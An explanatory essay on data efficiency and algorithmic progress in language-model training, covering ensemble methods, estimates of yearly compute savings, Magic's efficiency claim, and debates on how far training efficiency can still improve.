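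Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold saving in data when they continued training an existing model on math text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three math tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion got 39.2%. But the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings. On the smaller set, smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, so tuning the 73-billion-token run would probably have reduced the saving.

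### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this problem into a public contest. All entrants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text, about 77 million words, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Some tracks limit the running time, while another allows almost unlimited compute.

Q Labs compared several optimizers over repeated passes and found that Muon did better than AdamW and SOAP, though it published no margins. The starting entry reached a loss of 3.402 in 47 minutes on eight H100 chips. By 23 April, a 68-hour run on 32 chips had lowered the record in the nearly unlimited track to 3.001.

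Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe a more systematic way to build such ensembles:

1. Train a model in short cycles of two passes through the text. In each cycle, the learning rate starts high and then falls. Save a copy of the model at the end.
2. After the first few cycles, train each new copy to match the previous copy's probabilities as well as to predict the actual next token.
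3. Using text kept out of training, fit a weight for each copy, then average the copies' predictions with those weights.

With a 1.8-billion-parameter model and a total of 256 passes, q0 reached a loss of 3.003. Eight separately trained models reached 3.048 with the same number of passes. q0 matched that loss after about 56 passes. Without the second step, q0's loss was 3.028. Copies with poor individual losses sometimes received large weights because they were right where the others were wrong.

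Mandal and colleagues estimate that the eight separate models were about 10 times as data-efficient as the contest's reference model, and that q0 was about 12 times as efficient. A longer run with 960 passes reached 12.9 times. They also report savings of up to 16-fold based on the average of three question-answering tests. Those figures are less reliable, because q0's average score was only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points above the eight models', and the standard error on each test was 1.0 to 1.3 points.

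### Paying for text with arithmetic

The table compares the text each method used with the amount its reference recipe would need to reach the same loss. The last column counts a token again each time a model trains on it. The figure there for the five-model ensemble assumes 16 passes per model, following Kim and colleagues' usual rule.

| Method | Text used | Equivalent text | Tokens processed |
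|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 200 million | 420 million | 1.6 billion |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million | 750 million | 16 billion |
| Slowrun, eight separate models | 100 million | 1 billion | 26 billion |
| q0, 256 passes | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 26 billion |
| q0, 960 passes | 100 million | 1.3 billion | 96 billion |

The savings in the two studies are not directly comparable because the reference recipes differ. Within each study, the arithmetic required rises steeply as the saving grows. Kim and colleagues' single model achieved a 2.09-fold saving, and their ensemble achieved a 3.75-fold saving with about ten times as much arithmetic.

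In q0, each token also takes more arithmetic than usual, because ten of the model's 30 layers run five times. The 256-pass run takes about 50 times as much arithmetic as one pass of an ordinary model of the same size over the equivalent amount of fresh text, and the 960-pass run takes about 170 times as much. The second step's extra predictions add to this. Unless the ensemble is distilled into a single model, every copy must also run each time someone uses the ensemble.

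This would not be worthwhile for a developer with plenty of unused text, but it could become so as compute grows faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. At that rate, compute grows 50-fold in less than three years.

Some gains require much less extra computation. Between February and late April 2026, entrants in the Slowrun's one-hour track lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195, while the running time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. If loss falls with more text roughly as it does in Mandal and colleagues' results, getting the same improvement from text alone would take about twice as much of it. The changes included reshuffling the text between passes, averaging weights from different points in the run, and training the model to predict several tokens ahead. A new variant of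 Muon lowered the loss by only 0.003.

These experiments show that standard recipes leave a good deal unlearned even in a small amount of text, but they have not come close to a child's efficiency. The best Slowrun result learns about as much from 100 million tokens as a standard recipe would from 1.3 billion, while a frontier model trains on at least 10 trillion. No one has shown that a tenfold saving in tokens would hold at that scale, where even a few extra passes over the data would be extremely expensive.

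## What algorithmic progress has delivered so far

Developers can now match many older models with far less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although most estimates also include the effect of better training text. Forecasters often extend the trend to guess how much more compute developers could save. The trend's implications for optimizers depend on which changes produced the savings.

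### Matching AlexNet with less arithmetic

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking the compute needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs. For each later network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images the network had to process in training to match AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and half as much arithmetic per pass, so it used 44 times less compute in total, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

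Hernandez and Brown credit the saving mainly to network design, including sparser connections and shortcuts between layers, and to choosing a suitable network size. They report using the same optimizer, SGD with momentum, for all the networks they compared, although they relied on the developers' figures for EfficientNet. A better update rule therefore explains little of the saving.

The learning rate schedule mattered more. When the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 passes, many of the newer networks matched AlexNet on the 31st pass. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often made them two to four times as efficient by this measure, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. This fits the river-valley picture, in which a high learning rate hides progress the network has already made.

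The 44-fold figure also depends on how long AlexNet trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and measuring from that point would lower the figure to 30-fold. On the other hand, the method leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems, because none of them had reached its accuracy with any amount of compute.

### Yearly rates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a trend to 231 models published up to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let the value of each training token grow with the date of publication:

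effective tokens = tokens × e^(rate × years)

Parameters have a similar formula with their own rate. Under these formulas, a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more training text. In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold reduction. They caution that they never observed a gain that large in their data, and that their method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text.

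A second study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. The team came from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind. In their model,

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute under an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The different sizes within a generation of Meta's Llama models share a recipe, so comparing them gives an estimate of k, which averaged 0.168 across three generations. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

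The least reliable part of the estimate is k. Estimating it from the Llama 2 models alone gives a rate of 4x a year, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x. The less capability improves with extra compute, the more of the observed improvement the formula attributes to better training recipes.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a simpler method. Scher picked a narrow band of capability that some model had already reached, found later models that reached it with less compute, and drew a line through them. The median result was a 16x reduction per year in the compute needed, and Scher's overall guess was 20x.

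| Performance held fixed | Fall in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7x | None |
| Loss on standard text collections | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Bands of capability already reached (Scher) | 20x | 2x to 200x |

Part of the difference comes from what each method measures. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect later training and text chosen to teach the skills being tested. Scher's method measures how little compute developers need to match an old result, which can be much easier than producing a new one, for instance by distilling a larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was distilled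 from, with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

Sparse data can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that continued every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The statistical fits assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption can bias the results considerably, and that correcting for it might lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

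Ho's own guess, including later stages of training, is that algorithmic progress is about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. He finds a 10x rate hard to explain by new algorithms alone. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought about a million-fold gain, yet the two models are not very different in design.

### Many small changes and two large ones

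In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by changing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87x |
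| Training with AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67x |
| Encoding the positions of tokens by rotation | 1.44x |
| A newer nonlinear function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17x |
| Choice among common learning rate schedules | under 1.05x |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together, the transformer needed 1.33 times as much compute. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 3.55 times. Including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, the total gain was 7.9x instead of 21.7x. Published estimates for better text, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raise the total to about 76x, still almost 300 times less than 22,000x.

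The 1.67x gain measured for AdamW probably understates its value in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues used batches of about 8,000 tokens, and they found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with SGD once batches were more than twice that size. Large runs now use batches of millions of tokens, where correcting for curvature helps most. But choosing AdamW over SGD hardly changed the exponent of the loss curve, so these tests are no evidence that AdamW's advantage grows with compute at a fixed small batch size.

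The architecture did change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, subtracted an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a total loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times less to reach 4.4 nats. All these networks used AdamW, so none of the gap comes from a change of optimizer.

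The other change that matters more at scale is how developers divide compute between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on parameters. With ten times the compute, their rule gives about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text, whereas the later Chinchilla rule increases both roughly equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which the Chinchilla rule saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ operations, 1.8x at 10²¹ and about 7x at 10²³. The mistake in Kaplan's rule was therefore hard to notice until runs became very large.

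Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for typical notable models in 2023, the fits give a gain of 352x from the switch to transformers and 3.7x from the Chinchilla rule. All the other changes add only 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. Because gains multiply in this calculation, the researchers compare them by their logarithms. The first two make up 88% of the total:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

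These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and took roughly 10¹⁷ operations to train, about 100,000 times fewer than the runs to which the fit is applied. Keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed but changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Better settings at each size might also give the LSTM a steeper curve. The 3.7x figure assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule and then switched, which is unknown for many of the models.

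The finding that the small changes add up to less than a tenfold gain is more certain than the 88% share. Still, the two large changes account for most of the total in all of the researchers' sensitivity tests.

### How an old invention can look like steady progress

Suppose an old method's reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.06 and a new method's as compute to the power −0.08, and that the two do equally well at 10¹² operations. Beyond that point, an improvement that takes ten times as much compute with the old method takes only 5.6 times as much (10^0.75) with the new one. Suppose also that everyone adopts the new method at once and never improves it, while the largest run grows about fourfold a year.

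| Year | Largest run, new method | Old method's compute for the same loss | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10x |
| 5 | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 100x |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | 1,000x |

A researcher who compares each year's best model with the old method sees algorithms improving by 58% a year for a decade, even though nobody has invented anything since year 0. Using the new method as the baseline shows no progress. A university that still trains with 10¹⁵ operations gets the same tenfold gain in year 10 as it did at the start.

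Gundlach and colleagues get similar numbers for real designs. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

The 2024 estimate could therefore fairly describe how much compute developers saved relative to old methods, yet provide little evidence of how often they found better ones. Ho and colleagues (2025) also assume that a recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and report that they had too little data to test this properly. If much of the measured gain comes from making models larger, the trend would slow when compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding small improvements at the same pace.

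Scale can't explain all the progress, though. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Better text

Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data. Patel and Han (2026) later tested this idea on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public text collection, then trained models on the different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Different texts have different irreducible losses, so they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests rather than their losses.

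Switching from the oldest training text to the newest saved 12.0x, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest saved 3.7x. The recipe covers the architecture, learning rate schedule, starting weights and optimizer, so the optimizer can account for only part of the 3.7x.

The newest text and newest recipe together gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, while multiplying their separate gains would give 44x. As in the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, combining the gains from improvements measured separately overstates their joint effect, although noisy test scores may explain some of the difference here.

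These results may not carry over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, so careful filtering probably helps it more. Some recipe changes mainly keep very large runs stable and save little in small ones. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty in the 3.7x figure to be larger than their error bars.

### Nanochat's 600-fold fall in cost

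Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He estimates a two- to threefold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold from a group of changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps another twofold from methods they left out, for a total of roughly ninefold at most. Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so his estimate is not independent support for theirs. He also says he has no experience training language models.

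As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes offers a guess at how this roughly 600-fold fall breaks down.

| Possible source | Factor | Saves operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | No |
| Faster code and better use of the chips | 2.5x | No |
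| Better learning algorithms | 5x | Yes |
| Better training text | 8x | Yes |

Only the last two rows count under the definition of a compute multiplier used for judging algorithms, which leaves 40x. Patel and Han's experiment covers nearly the same years and gives 3.7x for recipes and 12x for text, so Byrnes's guesses for those two rows are at least plausible. On a log scale, an optimizer that saved 1.4x would account for about a fifth of the 5x and about 5% of the whole fall in cost.

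The 2.5x gain has a limit, because chips cannot exceed their rated speed and a stored number takes up at least one bit. The gain from better text may also run out, since developers can filter a fixed collection only so far. However, they can still commission new material from experts or generate it with other models.

### Differences between developers

If companies keep important methods secret, public recipes will understate what the best developers can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for signs of this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

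log-odds of a correct answer = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a score by 0.79. Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as 7.5 times as much compute, or about 3.5 times per year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. In the formula, the 7.5-fold gain raises a score of 50% to about 67%.

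The differences between developers were larger. Compared with a baseline group of small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times. Even after controlling for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a harder math test, that gap was 186-fold.

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in training data. Microsoft's small Phi models trained heavily on synthetic text, and the usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token, leaves out the compute used to generate that text. Developers can also adapt a model to the kind of question in the test. New optimizers can explain very little of the variation, since Muon appeared only in 2024 and the data end in early 2025.

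Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the highest-scoring models' performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between the top models of the first and last periods. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on the test fell 50-fold.

### The dispute over fourfold a year

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei estimates that algorithmic progress now runs at about 4x a year. He starts from the 1.68x a year in a 2020 paper by his team, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. His estimate is higher because he says progress has probably sped up and the older figure left out gains from using hardware efficiently.

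A gain of 4x a year compounds to about 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes finds that impossible to believe for transformers, which changed little over the period. Even if the rate was lower in the past, he thinks Amodei's view implies a gain of at least 3,000x, and he suspects that some of that is double-counting.

Multiplying growth in compute by gains in algorithms can count the same improvement twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but its software can't keep them all busy, and the share of their capacity that does useful work drops from 60% to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the code and bring the share back to 60%. The rewrite is a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company does only twice as much useful arithmetic as it did before adding the chips. Multiplying the twofold growth in compute by the 1.5-fold gain gives 3x, which is too high. The same problem arises when new chips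 support less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training method to use it.

It isn't clear that Amodei makes this mistake, because he doesn't say which gains make up the 4x. His figure covers the use of hardware as well as changes to the model, and he offers it as a guess about the present rate. Byrnes's 30% a year is an average since 2018 for learning algorithms alone. Both could be roughly right, in which case we could infer little about better optimizers from Amodei's number.

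### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold saving

The boldest recent claim comes from Magic, an AI coding company. According to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic's new model matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer operations, for about $0.5 million. Another run with ten times the compute had lower loss than all the publicly available base models (models that have finished only pre-training) in Magic's tests.

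Magic measured loss per byte of text to allow a fair comparison between models that tokenize text differently. It trained models with about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, fitted a curve to their losses, and used the curve to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each rival. The multiplier is the rival's training compute divided by that amount.

| Held-out text | Against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
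|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48x | 31x | 47x |
| Recent research papers | 45x | 41x | 35x |
| Solutions to math problems | 127x | 58x | 15x |
| Computer science papers | 120x | 108x | 69x |
| Math papers | 21x | 16x | 22x |

The company took several precautions against testing its model on text it had already seen. The test code came from the company's own codebase and from private codebases it bought from startups, and the test papers were recent and little cited. The company removed any document that shared a 96-character passage with the training data or was too similar to it. It extracted the test documents with different software from what it used to prepare its training text, because a model can learn the quirks of such software.

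These steps don't remove the advantage of training on similar material. Magic aims for coding and AI research, and deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sports. On the private code, ten times more compute lowered Magic's loss by only 4%, from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte. Choosing training text more like this code would therefore look like a tenfold gain in efficiency if it lowered the loss by 4%. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI may have spent more of their compute on subjects that these tests don't cover. The result also depends heavily on which rival is used for comparison, ranging in the table from 15x to 127x on the same math solutions.

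For comparison, Magic says that Moonshot AI's and Meta's own publications indicate smaller gains over Kimi K2, 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Muse Spark. If the measures are comparable, Magic's advantage over K3 on the first three kinds of text would be about 12- to 23-fold. Moonshot AI had already trained K2 with a variant of Muon, so the switch from AdamW to Muon can't explain K3's gain.

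Magic has relatively few chips, so it has an obvious interest in showing that better training can replace them. It asked Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, to check the losses of the rival models, but that check does not cover Magic's own losses or its count of operations. Outside tests of Magic's model on tasks the company did not choose would be stronger evidence, especially since a lower loss doesn't always lead to better performance after later training.

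Magic attributes its result to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and choice of text, whose gains multiplied. If the gains did multiply, thirty changes that each improved efficiency by 14% would be enough for 50x. If Magic's optimizer were 1.4 times as efficient as DeepSeek's, the other changes would still have to improve efficiency about 36x. Magic also found that many ideas that help tiny models do nothing for large ones.

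## Estimates of how much room is left

We can't infer from past gains how much training can still improve. Some researchers estimate the distance to a limit directly, usually by comparing machines with the human brain. Others argue from experience that each approach to AI soon delivers most of the gains it can. Their estimates of the remaining improvement range from very little to about 12 orders of magnitude.

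### The 12-order estimate

The figure of 12 comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, and it calls this a rough research note. The calculation has three steps:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations.
2. A future GPT-6 takes 10²⁹. This assumes that training compute grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation is about as useful in the model as in the brain, the model is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.
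3. The brain is not the limit either. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders.

The total is 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12, which would be a compute multiplier of a trillion.

Real training runs have used far fewer than 10²⁹ operations. The largest one known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest model of 2026, based on the chips available to leading developers. Using these figures in the second step lowers the total by about two orders of magnitude.

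| Training run | Operations | Gap to a human lifetime | Total room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed GPT-6 | 10²⁹ | 5.0 orders | 9 to 15 orders |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 orders | 6.7 to 12.7 orders |
| Largest model of 2026 (Nesov) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 orders | 7.1 to 13.1 orders |

These replacements are uncertain too, because developers rarely publish their compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude Opus 4 at 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations and marks the estimate as speculative. Nesov projects that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ operations around 2030. The gap would then be 5 orders of magnitude, as Forethought assumed, but only because developers had bought more chips.

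The second step has a deeper problem, because a ratio of operations measures efficiency only if the model and the person end up equally capable. Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train, fewer than the estimate for a human lifetime, but that doesn't make it a more efficient learner than a person. Frontier models know far more than any individual and still fail at some things that people find easy, so it isn't clear which training run to compare with a lifetime.

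### Counting the brain's operations

The figure of 10²⁴ assumes the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses passes on a signal once a second, and each signal is worth 10 operations, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second. But counting a signal as 10 operations, rather than 1 or 100, is hard to justify. Joe Carlsmith reviewed the question in 2020 and thought that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second could plausibly match what the brain does. That range alone puts the gap between Grok 4 and a human lifetime between 0.7 and 4.7 orders of magnitude.

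Brains and training runs can be compared by energy use without defining a brain operation. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in a billion seconds. Forethought puts current chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, so Grok 4's training would take at least 5 × 10¹³ joules, or 2,500 times as much. This gap of 3.4 orders of magnitude reflects the efficiency of both the chips and the algorithm, so better training methods could not close all of it.

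The answer also depends on whether we count evolution's work. In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹ operations. If we add that to a human lifetime, today's training looks 14 orders of magnitude more efficient than nature's. But if evolution mainly found a way of learning, as Patel thinks, its work corresponds to the research behind a training method and doesn't belong in a comparison of single training runs. Even so, finding such a method might take a lot of search, as it did for evolution.

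### Going beyond the brain

The third step contributes the most to the total and has the least evidence. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how learning could become more efficient than in the brain and how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. They first added the upper guesses to get 12 orders of magnitude, then lowered the figure to 10 because 12 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. After a reader pointed out that the guesses add up to 14, they corrected the sum but kept 10 in their main results. Their later summary, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, uses a range of 6 to 16 orders for all the gains that remain once AI can automate AI research, and describes this range as involving "a fair amount of guesswork".

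Overlap is a serious concern because gains measured separately have usually shrunk when researchers combined them. In Patel and Han's experiment, the joint saving was 15x instead of the expected 44x, or 72% of the expected gain on a log scale. Shrinking 14 orders of magnitude in the same proportion gives 10, but nobody knows whether that proportion would hold for such different improvements.

Some of the assumptions can be roughly checked, including the one that people spend little of their time on focused study. Twelve years of school, at six hours a day for 180 days a year, come to about 13,000 hours, or 7% of a 32-year-old's waking hours. If the rest taught nothing useful, dropping it would reduce the total 14-fold. But children start school already able to see, talk and handle objects. If those first six years cannot be shortened, even perfect teaching afterward could reduce a 32-year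 total only about fivefold, which is less than an order of magnitude.

A second factor is that the brain has far more synapses than its experience can make full use of. The corrected Chinchilla formula can illustrate this, although it describes language models. Suppose each synapse is a parameter and everything a person experiences by age 31 is worth a trillion tokens. The formula then predicts that a smaller network, with 340 billion parameters, could reach the same loss from 5.8 trillion tokens with about 50 times less compute. This supports Forethought's case, because developers already train near that balance of parameters and data, and the brain does well without it. But the smaller network saves compute by using almost six times as much data.

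If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations and the limit is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude lower, some algorithm could produce a learner as capable as a person with 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ operations. The midpoint, 10¹⁷, is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues used to train a transformer with 29 million parameters. With that much compute, a 1-billion-parameter model could process 17 million tokens, less than a tenth of the words that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. With 10¹⁴ operations, it could process about 13,000 words. A network that used only a small fraction of its parameters for each word could process more, but reaching the optimistic end of the range, 10¹⁴, would still require a learner that works very differently from anything developers train today.

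How much room is left must also depend on what the model has to be able to do. Dividing Chinchilla's training compute by a trillion would leave enough to train a model of its size on 1.4 tokens. A smaller model might match Chinchilla's abilities, but at some point there would be too little compute for it to learn what it needs to know. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that reducing the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability is easier at first than improving the best models, but probably reaches a limit sooner.

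### A limit without a law behind it

Forethought bases its estimate for chips on a physical limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit always takes some energy, and one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. If an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, a chip can't do more than 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule without a different kind of computing, called reversible computing. Today's chips do about 10¹³, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit. The software estimate rests on one example of an efficient learner, the brain, and on guesses about how far other learners could surpass it, rather than on a comparable law.

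Even a firm limit would reveal little about which algorithms researchers can find, because it wouldn't show how to reach the limit or how much work that would take. Forethought acknowledges that progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit. One small example is the near-exact curvature step, which nobody yet knows how to compute efficiently.

Davidson and Houlden note that the largest well-documented fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was about two orders of magnitude, over three years. A gain of ten orders of magnitude would be far larger than that. The cost of a transistor did fall by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, but transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, and engineers had a clear way to keep improving them by making them smaller.

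### The argument for a ceiling

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought. The first is that people who try to do something in machine learning very quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing it with their data and hardware. The second is that there are a huge number of possible improvements, which would take thousands of person-years to discover and would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

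Byrnes mostly belongs to the first school, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match the best AI systems of 2017 within about three years. If so, most of the progress between 1990 and 2017 came from better hardware and data, and the algorithms were comparatively easy to find once those existed.

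Byrnes's main evidence is his estimate that, apart from two large changes, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018. He doesn't consider this case study strong evidence for either school. It is also better evidence of how quickly researchers found improvements than of how many remain, because a small gain could mean either that few improvements are left or that researchers searched badly.

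Byrnes's ceiling applies only within a paradigm, a general approach such as training transformers on text. He expects a future paradigm that would not rely on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to go from random starting weights to human-level intelligence. He could therefore accept that the total room for improvement is very large, but he disagrees with the second school about how the improvement would happen. If he is right, steady work on today's methods will soon stop producing gains, and most of the improvement will come from a new idea.

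Others define the problem more carefully and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that the right problem is to choose the model's size, shape and sparsity and the amount of data so as to reach a target loss in the fewest operations, given unlimited natural text, and that nobody was properly solving it before Chinchilla. Earlier researchers often had too little data or stopped adding compute too soon. In their view, much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from researchers becoming more willing and able to run larger experiments. By this account, the gain since GPT-3 was only about sixfold for ordinary transformers, and not much remains beyond a few easy improvements, such as mixture-of-experts designs and less precise arithmetic.

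The easy improvements may be larger than that sounds. Nesov cites tests in which a model that used one in eight of its parameters for each token needed about a third as much compute as an ordinary model, and one that used one in 30 needed about a sixth. But the best amount of text per active parameter rose about threefold and sixfold, respectively. Nesov expects the largest developers to run short of text within a few years, which could cancel part of the saving. The argument explicitly excludes better data, a large source of recent gains.

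### Many small improvements

The second school argues that large savings don't require a breakthrough, because small gains multiply. Forty independent changes that each saved 5% of the compute would cut the total almost eightfold. One reader who disagreed with Byrnes counted more than 40 published innovations, including several that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested but that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use in their models. Few of these innovations have been reliably measured at large scale, and experience with combined gains suggests that multiplying their individual savings would overstate the total.

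A post from Redwood Research is more optimistic. Its author guesses that algorithmic progress, including reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, was worth about 4.5x a year in the two years before May 2025. The author expects much more to be possible, and thinks that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the newest methods would not have been much worse than the best systems of that time. This judgment is about overall ability, so it doesn't show how much room remains in pre-training or in the optimizer.

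Small improvements can also become harder to find even if they never reach a ceiling. Another reader of Byrnes's essay reported a fit to the records in the modded-nanogpt speedrun, which ranks entries by training time. At first, training time was proportional to the number of records raised to the power −0.80, but after about the 12th record the exponent was −0.53. At that rate, doubling the number of records cuts the time by 31%, and a further tenfold cut would take 77 times as many records. Records can come from faster code as well as better learning, and one small benchmark may not be typical. But if research as a whole follows a curve like this, the remaining room depends mainly on how easily people or machines can produce and test new ideas.

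### What automated search has found

AI agents can already carry out parts of that search. The largest published speedup comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic gives each of its new Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

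This is progress in implementation, since the small model doesn't learn more from each example or step. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. If Claude left the arithmetic unchanged, the original code used less than 2% of the chip's capacity. Large training runs are much better engineered. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected reports of runs between 2022 and 2025 that used 38% to 55% of capacity, so rewriting their code could make them at most 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast on the same chips.

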